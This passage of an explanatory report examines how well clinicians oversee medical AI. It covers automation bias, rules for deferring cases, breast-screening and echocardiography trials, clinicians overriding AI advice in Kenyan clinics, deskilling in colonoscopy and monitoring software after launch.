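A general course on AI appears to offer limited protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though all of them had taken such a course. The nudge trial can't show how much such training helps either, because it required all participants to have at least ten hours of it, including practice in evaluating a model's output.

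Training may still help doctors in other ways. Cusacovich and colleagues note that recent work suggests doctors benefit more when they receive AI-literacy training or work with the AI in a collaborative design. But a doctor's score can rise because she accepts more correct advice, even if she catches no more of the AI's errors.

Training reviewers on the particular software's weaknesses should, in theory, be more useful because it tells them where to be suspicious. Suppose the nodule software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and 30 of these errors are among the 100 scans from one older machine. A radiologist who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs corrects 20 errors and makes 19 new ones.

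- After a general warning about AI errors, suppose she catches 50% but wrongly overrides 4%. She corrects 25 errors and makes 38 new ones, so her review now lowers accuracy.
- After a warning about the older machine, suppose she catches 60% and wrongly overrides 4% on its scans only. She corrects 26 errors and makes about 20 new ones.

These figures are invented, but they show why the content of the training matters. The instructions that the EU AI Act requires from developers should give hospitals some of the information they need, but hospitals would have to find local weaknesses themselves. They would also have to repeat the training after each major software update. Otherwise, a radiologist who still distrusts the AI's outputs on scans from the older machine after the developer has fixed the fault will override correct ones.

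Reviewers could learn about these weaknesses from feedback on their own mistakes. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues found slightly better results in experiments with feedback, but the difference was uncertain. Planted errors might make feedback more practical in hospitals, because the correct diagnosis is already known and the radiologist could see it as soon as she finished the case. A trial could give this immediate feedback to half of a department's radiologists, then compare the share of errors each half catches in a new set of cases.

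Evidence on training at earlier career stages is also sparse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used a web application with a chatbot. It notes that little research has evaluated automation bias among students at this stage.

The confidence ratings in this table are about whether each design helps clinicians catch the AI's errors in practice, unless another purpose is stated.

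| Design | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician judges before seeing the AI's answer | Everett and colleagues: 82%, against 85% when the AI went first; difference not significant | Low |
| Display of agreements and disagreements | Everett and colleagues: scores 7 to 10 points above conventional resources, but no test of the display alone | Moderate for higher scores on written cases; low for catching errors |
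| General accuracy figure with a traffic light | Qazi and colleagues: 7.6 points higher, with errors planted in half of the cases | Moderate for planted errors; low for the AI's own errors |
| Calibrated probabilities or sets of diagnoses | Indirect, from the traffic light in the nudge trial | Low |
| Planted errors in routine work | Evans and colleagues: radiologists missed 30% of planted cancers in routine work, against 12% in a laboratory | Moderate as a way to measure the catch rate; low as a way to raise it |
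| Training and feedback on known weaknesses | Indirect: physicians with general AI training still scored 14 points lower with flawed advice | Low |

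## Which cases should a clinician read?

Most of the designs above assume that a clinician reviews every output, but with deferral the AI system decides some cases itself. As in the earlier example of hard and easy scans, this can give more correct diagnoses than reviewing everything, if the hospital can identify in advance which cases a clinician would help with.

### When the AI should decide alone

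The AI should decide a case only if the expected harm from its errors is less than the expected harm from the clinician's errors plus the cost of the clinician's time. Expected harm is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do.

The table applies the rule to three invented chest scans. It uses the harms from the thyroid example, 19 units for a missed cancer and 1 for an unnecessary biopsy. It also assumes that a radiologist's time counts as 0.05 units per scan, so reading 20 scans counts as much as one unnecessary biopsy.

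| Scan | AI's answer | AI's mistakes per 1,000 such scans | Radiologist's mistakes per 1,000 such scans | AI's expected cost | Radiologist's expected cost, with time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No nodule | 2 missed cancers | 1 missed cancer | 0.038 | 0.019 + 0.05 = 0.069 | AI |
| B | Harmless nodule | 30 missed cancers | 10 missed cancers | 0.57 | 0.19 + 0.05 = 0.24 | Radiologist |
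| C | Cancer | 400 unnecessary biopsies | 380 unnecessary biopsies | 0.40 | 0.38 + 0.05 = 0.43 | AI |

The radiologist should read scans like B, even though the AI is right on 97% of them, because she would avoid two-thirds of the missed cancers. The AI is right on only 60% of scans like C, but she would barely do better. The rule only chooses between the AI and the radiologist, so for scan C a third option, such as a repeat scan in three months, might be better than either.

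The answer also depends on how scarce radiologists are. If the radiologist's time were valued at only 0.01 units per scan, she should read all three. Where each scan she reads delays another patient, her time is worth more, and the same software should decide more cases alone. Two hospitals could therefore reasonably apply different rules to the same product.

### Why the AI's confidence is a poor guide

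The simplest way to defer is to set a threshold, so that the AI decides whenever its confidence is above, say, 95%. This fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the nodule software is 98% confident on 800 scans and is right on 784 of them, so its confidence is calibrated on average. But 20 of the 800 scans come from an older machine, and the software is wrong on 12 of these and on 4 of the other 780.

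The threshold sends none of those 12 errors to the radiologist. Raising it to 99% would send her all 800 scans. The model computes its confidence from the same features as its answer, so features that lead to a wrong answer can also lead to high confidence in it.

A threshold also doesn't account for how well the clinician would do. Google DeepMind (2023) addressed this with CoDoC, a system that uses past cases to learn when to use the AI's answer and when to defer to a clinician. For each past case, it needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It estimates whether the AI or the clinicians were more accurate in each range of scores. If clinicians did better at scores between 0.90 and 0.95, CoDoC would pass new cases in that range to them even though the AI was confident.

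On past mammograms from British screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with arbitration, while missing cancers at the same rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

However, CoDoC would not fix the problem with the older machine. The 12 errors have the same score as the other 788 scans, so if radiologists are right on 97% of all 800, CoDoC would leave every scan to the AI. A rule based on both the score and the machine could separate the errors from the other scans.

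The CoDoC results also came from records of clinicians reading ordinary caseloads. A radiologist who received only the deferred cases would see cancer much more often, and Evans and colleagues' breast screening experiment suggests this could change how many cancers she misses. Later large breast screening studies tested how radiologists work with AI in practice, but they divided the cases more simply than CoDoC does, using fixed cut-offs on the AI's score.

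### One reader or two in breast screening

Where two radiologists read each mammogram, AI can take over some of the reading while at least one radiologist still reads every woman's examination. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

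*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the mammogram but missed, and others grew later.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 among 53,043 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 among 52,872 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just below that.

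The trial therefore shows that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but it does not show that AI made them less common. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on detection is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Together with the number of interval cancers, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The difference matches the 29% increase from an earlier analysis cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

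Screening found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Some might never have caused harm. All of these cancers raise the sensitivity figure equally, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success.

AI support also reduced radiologists' reading by 44% in the trial's first analysis. A single reader for every examination would have halved it, so the software seldom assigned a second reader. Recalls for more tests rose slightly in that analysis, from 2.0% to 2.2%, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

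The extra detections in MASAI probably came from the marks and risk scores, which guided where the remaining radiologist looked and how carefully. Removing a second reader can't by itself find more cancers. MASAI tested the marks and scores together with the division of cases, so it can't show how the division would perform without them.

### Normal labels and a second look

Eisemann and colleagues' study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose for each examination whether to use software from the company Vara. Three of the study's authors work for Vara.

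The software gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and treats the two ends of the scale differently:

- Below a low cut-off, it labels the examination "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. This covered 59% of examinations in the AI group.
- Above a high cut-off, which about 1.5% of examinations exceed, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist then judges the examination unsuspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and she must accept or reject it.

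The remaining four in ten examinations get neither a label nor an alert.

Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 examinations and accepted it on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the result when they say that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. They also could not yet tell whether there were more cancers among the 1,156 examinations where radiologists rejected the alert.

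The normal labels may have led radiologists to overlook a few cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where the software computed the same labels but radiologists did not see them, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The gap could also be due to chance or to which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI, and they recalled similar shares of these women in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%). Even if the label caused the whole gap, it would account for about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after an alert.

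Overall, Eisemann and colleagues report 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These figures depend heavily on an adjustment. Some radiologists preferred the AI viewer for examinations labelled normal and their ordinary software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by weighting examinations so that the two groups had a similar mix of AI predictions and readers. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, an increase of only 8%, and recalls were more common with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000).

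MASAI avoids this problem because it assigned women to AI-supported screening at random. The two groups should therefore be alike even in ways that nobody measured, and a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the AI-supported arrangement. PRAIM can only correct for what the researchers recorded. If radiologists switched to their ordinary viewer when an image looked difficult for a reason the AI's prediction didn't capture, the adjusted comparison could still be wrong. A check for leftover bias found an average difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%.

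PRAIM covers a wider range of readers and equipment, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. It also gives more reason to question whether the extra cancers matter, because the increase of one cancer per 1,000 women included 0.6 per 1,000 that were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never becomes dangerous.

Eisemann and colleagues also summarise ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The table compares it with the other two studies.

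| Study | Who reads | Cancers found, compared with two radiologists | Recalls | Radiologists' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two radiologists, depending on the risk score | 29% more | 2.2%, against 2.0% (early analysis) | 44% less |
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI and one radiologist | 4% more | 4% fewer | About half |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, at least one with labels and alerts | 17.6% more, after adjustment | 2.5% fewer, not significant | Still two readers |

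The studies used different software in different populations, so the table can't show which arrangement is best. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* avoids this problem by simulating five arrangements on the same past mammograms. In the simulation, automation bias made results worse when several people read each examination but better when one did. This is probably because a single reader who is less accurate than the AI gains by following it, while two readers who both follow it no longer provide independent opinions.

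### Signing what the AI has drafted

A hospital may prefer to have a clinician read every case and save time by having AI draft the report. The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial tested this approach for echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). Kaiser Permanente's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting* sets out a plan to randomly assign 1,200 past scans to AI, a sonographer (the specialist who performs the scan) or a cardiologist for a draft report. A different cardiologist would then finalise each report without knowing where the draft came from.

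*AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes the results presented in November 2026, which have not yet been peer-reviewed. Cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of AI drafts and 49.7% of human ones, close enough to meet the trial's standard for comparable accuracy. Changing any one of 15 items counted as substantial, so even infrequent changes to each item could produce these high rates. If changes to the items were independent, a chance of just under 5% per item would lead to substantial changes in about half of the drafts.

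Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved in the study, told O'Sullivan that the AI did about as well as sonographers but worse than cardiologists. It was better at assessing how well the heart pumps and worse at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Underestimating that narrowing could delay a valve replacement, so the number of changes alone does not measure harm.

The trial also can't show how many errors the cardiologists missed. Suppose 50 of every 100 drafts of one kind contain an error and cardiologists correct all 50, while 70 of every 100 drafts of another kind contain an error and they correct only 50. Cardiologists would change half the drafts of each kind, but 20 of every 100 final reports of the second kind would still be wrong. An independent panel would need to check the final reports to find these errors.

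How much time an AI draft saves depends on what it replaces. Cardiologists took an average of 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft, compared with 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI. But many cardiologists already start from a sonographer's draft, which took only 8 seconds longer to finalise than an AI draft (282 seconds compared with 274). Most of the benefit would therefore come from freeing the sonographer from drafting.

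*AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) reports that cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones. This makes the comparison fairer but less like clinical practice, where a cardiologist would usually know that software wrote the draft and might trust it either more or less as a result.

Conversational systems can work similarly. In 2025, Google researchers tested a version of AMIE, the company's conversational diagnostic system, that questioned patients by text but could not give them individual medical advice. It prepared a summary, possible diagnoses and a plan, and a primary care physician had to approve or edit these before the patient received any advice. The physician did not have to be present during the conversation.

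The researchers used 60 simulated cases to compare AMIE with two groups of clinicians, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of primary care physicians. All the clinicians had to gather information without giving advice. The decisions after physician review were better when AMIE had prepared the case. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally work under that restriction. The final decisions may also have been better only because AMIE's drafts were better, so the result doesn't show that the reviewing physicians caught AMIE's mistakes.

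### Where AI decides without a clinician

LumineticsCore already gives results on diabetic eye disease by itself. The task suits autonomous software because the question is narrow and a positive result leads to an eye examination rather than directly to treatment.

Clinicians could also read only some cardiac ultrasound scans. UltraSight's *Novice Users Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Cardiac Ultrasound Images With AI Guidance* (2026), a company release, describes a study in which students with four hours of training scanned 496 patients. Under the proposed workflow, a physician would read only the 15.1% of scans that the AI found abnormal or could not interpret. Of the patients whom this process cleared of a seriously weakened heart, 99.8% did not have one. The other 0.2% is about one patient in a study of this size, so the true share of cleared patients with the condition could be several times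 higher.

In breast screening, OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a paired trial in Córdoba, Spain, of a workflow that goes further than MASAI by letting the AI label low-risk mammograms normal with no human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Researchers compared this workflow with standard reading on the same examinations, so they could see which cancers the AI would have cleared.

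PRAIM gives an idea of how much reading time and how many recalls it takes to find a cancer among such mammograms. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination labelled normal. For the 154,891 in the AI group, that is at least 84 hours of reading and about 95 recalls for each of the 20 cancers radiologists found. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read these examinations, the increase in detection fell only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls were 15% lower than in the control group. Whether 84 hours per cancer is too much depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time.

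The head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, went further in 2026. He told a conference, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI", according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). He said this would bring major savings if regulations permitted it, and that AI was now better than people at finding breast cancers.

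Radiologists who want to keep a human reader argue that better average accuracy doesn't justify replacing radiologists with software. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University made this argument to Knowable Magazine, though not in reply to the New York proposal. In his hypothetical example, software detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90%, but the radiologists still find some of the 5% that the software misses.

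Langlotz doesn't count the correct AI answers that the radiologists would wrongly overrule. But even if AI is more accurate on average, that doesn't establish that it should decide every case. The deferral rule depends on how AI and the clinician compare on each kind of case, and the PRAIM software made no confident prediction for about 40% of mammograms.

MASAI, the largest trial, also gives limited support to AI-only reading in New York, because a radiologist read every mammogram and the AI mostly replaced the second reader. American hospitals usually have only one reader per mammogram, so replacing that radiologist would leave nobody to notice a cancer the software missed. The German figures and the Córdoba trial are closer to the evidence New York would need, but they concern only low-risk mammograms, so they support a proposal to let AI clear those mammograms much more strongly than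 one to replace radiologists in general.

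## What happens to oversight in everyday practice?

Review and deferral work only if clinicians use the software as intended, respond sensibly to its output and remain skilled enough to judge it. Studies from ordinary clinics suggest that clinicians often do not meet the first two conditions, while the evidence on whether they lose skill is mixed.

### When doctors stop using the tool

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 205 British general practices. The stethoscope's software checks for heart failure (a heart that pumps too weakly), abnormal heart rhythms and valve disease. The researchers randomly chose 96 practices, with about 702,000 registered patients, to receive the stethoscopes and training. The other 109, with about 851,000 patients, carried on as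 usual.

Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the stethoscopes did not significantly increase the detection of heart failure. This is an intention-to-treat result, so it covers every patient registered with a practice that received the stethoscopes, including the many who were never examined with one. National Herald's *AI-enabled stethoscopes may boost diagnosis of heart diseases* gives 1,342 new diagnoses of heart failure in the AI practices and 1,984 in the others, or about 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients. These raw rates don't account for differences between the practices, so they don't show that the stethoscopes did harm, but they don't suggest a benefit either.

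The manufacturer instead emphasises the comparison for patients whom a doctor examined with the device. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) reports that detection in this group was 2.3 times as high for heart failure and 3.5 times as high for atrial fibrillation, a common abnormal heart rhythm. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that the group consisted of 12,725 patients with symptoms of heart failure. They made up less than 2% of the patients registered with the AI practices.

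This comparison is weaker because doctors chose whom to examine. A reader commenting on the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) pointed out that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease, all of which make heart disease more likely. The researchers used propensity scoring, which compares patients who had a similar estimated chance of being examined, but the reader doubted that this could remove the problem. The statistician Thomas Lumley agreed that the results were less impressive than they first appeared.

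Propensity scoring, like the adjustment in PRAIM, can only use what the records contain. If a patient mentions that she gets breathless on the stairs, her doctor is more likely to use the new stethoscope and to order the tests that diagnose heart failure. She would probably be diagnosed sooner even if the software did nothing.

The intention-to-treat analysis could still have missed a real benefit, because so few patients had the examination. If 1% of the 12,725 would have received a heart failure diagnosis that year anyway, a device that multiplied detection by 2.3 would add about 165 diagnoses. That would raise the total in the AI practices by about 14%, and an increase of that size could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between practices.

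Many practices used the stethoscope less as the year went on. National Herald reports that they blamed the extra steps in the consultation and poor links with the electronic health record. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) attributes the lack of an overall increase to inconsistent use. Reader studies that show every participant the AI's output can't reveal this problem. The doctors who keep using an optional tool may also be those who trust it most, so their catch rate could differ from that of volunteers in an experiment.

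### When clinicians set aside good advice

Penda Health, a private network of clinics around Nairobi, avoided the extra steps by building its AI Consult tool into the electronic record. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. As the officer fills in the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o automatically analyses them and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to these clinics, describes a display in which green means no action is needed, yellow gives advice and red means the officer should review the decision. The clinician makes the diagnosis and the AI checks it, which reverses the usual arrangement, but the clinician still makes the final decision.

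*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial of the tool at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

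The adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the other group saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Because failure was so rare, even a good tool could not have reduced it by much.

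Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) as appropriate when the officer had the AI tool. However, the researchers found no clear improvement in several things that officers did, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Officers may have written down better reasoning without changing much of the care.

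The trial is also one of the few records of how clinicians respond to AI advice with real patients. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

Since the panel had doubts about the advice in only 82 cases, there must have been at least 150 in which officers completely rejected advice that the panel considered sound. Even if the panel disapproved of all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, it must also have disapproved of at least 521 of the other 805. An officer may sometimes have had a reason that was not in the notes, for example that the patient could not afford the drug. But such reasons would have to be very common to explain most of these decisions.

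This is almost the opposite of automation bias. An earlier review of records from the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), suggests that officers often didn't use the tool's help then either. They fully removed a risk present in their initial notes in only 8.0% of encounters. According to the review, they also did not take up harmful and beneficial advice equally, so a hospital can't assume that clinicians who ignore a lot of advice are ignoring the harmful parts.

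### Do clinicians lose the skill to check?

Clinicians who use AI every day may also become worse at working without it. Their catch rate would then probably fall, because it depends partly on how often they would be right on their own in cases the AI gets wrong.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. AI software can draw a box around a suspected growth on the video. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Endoscopists are often judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

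Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Once AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether the endoscopist used it, so doctors could not reserve it for difficult patients. According to the summary in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

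A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because other things, most obviously the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. Suppose that endoscopists find adenomas in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from 67% to 37%, the overall rate would drop from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in anyone's skill. A shift that large would be hard to miss, but several smaller changes in patients, staffing or workload could together produce the same fall.

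Comparison centres that had not yet introduced AI would have helped isolate its effect. If their detection rate had fallen by 4 points over the same months, AI would account for only about 2 points of the 6-point drop in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues stressed the limits of an observational study and called for more research, according to a release on the science news service Scimex.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists across 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm, a measure the Norwegian registry uses in place of the adenoma detection rate.

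| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's increase with AI was statistically significant after adjustment. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. Six endoscopists found growths less often at the end than before, five more often and two about as often.

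The two studies addressed slightly different questions. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Even if it does, clinicians at a hospital that uses AI permanently would stay in the situation the Polish team measured.

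Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software much. It didn't raise their detection rate, and some disliked its sound signal. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline. The confidence interval for the experienced group's before-to-after change includes a fall of roughly 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline after they began using AI. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described this result as reassuring. But endoscopists who already found many adenomas kept improving during the study, and improvement from practice could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. A trial would separate the effects of practice and AI if it randomly assigned endoscopists to have AI on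 most days or never, then compared their examinations without it.

### Who checks the software after launch?

Hospitals also need someone over the loop to watch the software's results as a whole. The blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) claims that this rarely happens. It cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. The post doesn't identify the review, so readers can't check which deployments it covered or what it counted as "formal".

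The headline is also stronger than the evidence supports. Researchers often write about a deployment soon after it starts, and they may leave routine monitoring out of a paper on accuracy. If all 12 hospitals monitored their software but each paper had only a 10% chance of mentioning it, there would still be a 28% chance that none of the papers did. To learn what the hospitals do, a researcher would have to ask them for their monitoring records.

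There is firmer evidence that bad performance can go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff could probably tell that many of the alerts were false, but a doctor who diagnosed a missed case by other means had little reason to check what the software had predicted.

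One inexpensive way to monitor software is to log how often clinicians override it, and *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes testing override rates as a safety indicator. Few hospitals appear to publish them, and the 232 rejected alerts in Kenya are a rare example. A single rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose that the software is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and that every override of a wrong output produces the right diagnosis:

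- One radiologist corrects 30 of the 50 errors and wrongly changes 19 correct outputs. She makes 49 overrides, and 961 of the final diagnoses are right.
- Another corrects 5 errors and wrongly changes 44 correct outputs. He also makes 49 overrides, but only 911 of the final diagnoses are right.

A hospital would learn more from a change in the override rate. If radiologists who usually override 5% of outputs start to override 12% on scans from one machine, someone should check the software on that machine. If the rate drifts down to 1%, either the software has improved or the radiologists have stopped checking its outputs, and a review of a few dozen cases should show which.

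Reports of harm are only beginning to appear. According to an opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. We can't tell from these reports how common harm is. If the software and the radiologist both missed Mrs Hale's nodule, for example, she might never learn that AI had been involved.

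A trial can track harm more systematically because its staff have to look for it. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. The researchers caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Its staff also found that a configuration error had given some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, and they fixed it promptly. An ordinary clinic with nobody assigned to check who was using the tool might have taken much longer to notice the error.

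### Is clinician oversight only symbolic?

Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, summarises a viewpoint in The Lancet by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that keeping a clinician in the loop offers "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection. They argue that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single doctor could, that a lone reviewer who is presumed to be neutral can easily miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and that clinicians work under pressures that leave little room to question the software. The viewpoint proposes treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and use the tools.

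The Kenyan officers completely followed fewer than one in five red alerts, whereas clinicians whose review was merely symbolic would approve nearly everything. This doesn't refute the viewpoint, because ignoring an alert took less effort than acting on it. A radiologist saves time by accepting a draft report, and an officer who has already written a plan saves time by keeping it, so in both cases a busy clinician may leave things as they are. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, which fits the claim about pressure, but the trial did not test whether longer consultations would have led to better decisions.

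Davy van de Sande and colleagues are more optimistic about what a hospital can do. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* explains that they agree a clinician's presence is not enough, but think her judgement would be an effective safeguard if she had knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to plan for these four conditions from the purchase of a system until its retirement. The table gives possible ways to measure each one.

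| Condition | What a hospital could measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Share of users who can name the software's known weaknesses; accuracy on a yearly set of cases read without AI | The fall in unaided detection that Budzyń and colleagues reported |
| Time | Time from opening an output to signing the report, compared between busy and quiet shifts | The 11-minute consultations in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues |
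| Authority | Extra minutes needed to reject an output rather than accept it; share of rejections that a senior colleague reverses | The doctor in the thyroid example, who had to justify only an override |
| Ability to intervene | Share of outputs that arrive before the clinician signs; time from a reported fault to shutdown in a practice drill | The scattered results in the chest CT example, some of which arrive late in the reading |

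A good score on these measures would not prove that oversight works. The Kenyan officers had the authority and practical ability to act on the alerts, yet the panel disagreed with most of their decisions. Speed is also ambiguous, since an expert may need only seconds to dismiss an obvious false alarm. A hospital would therefore need to compare the measures with the catch rate, which it could estimate by planting errors.

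The hospital could also test whether a missing condition causes radiologists to miss errors. Half of a radiology department could have a lighter caseload for three months, then swap with the other half. If radiologists caught clearly more planted errors with the lighter caseload, lack of time would be part of the problem, and the hospital could fix it with staffing. If the catch rate stayed at 20% even after the hospital improved all four conditions, the claim that review is largely symbolic would look much stronger.

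A reviewer who had everything on van de Sande and colleagues' list could still overlook a fault that affects few of her patients, as in the earlier examples of a single machine. If software missed 10% of cancers in most patients but 30% in one group that makes up 2% of cancer patients, a radiologist who sees 50 cancer patients a year would see only about one patient from that group each year. Abulibdeh and colleagues' concern about inequity applies most strongly here, because the hospital would find the problem only if someone compared its pooled results by patient group.

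## Do explanations help clinicians spot errors?

Van de Sande and colleagues want clinicians to know about the system they oversee. Developers often try to supply some of that knowledge by adding an explanation to each output. They hope that a radiologist who sees why the software called a nodule cancerous will notice when the reason is bad.

Like any other change to the review step, an explanation helps if it raises the catch rate without raising the false override rate. The baseline here is the same AI output shown without an explanation.

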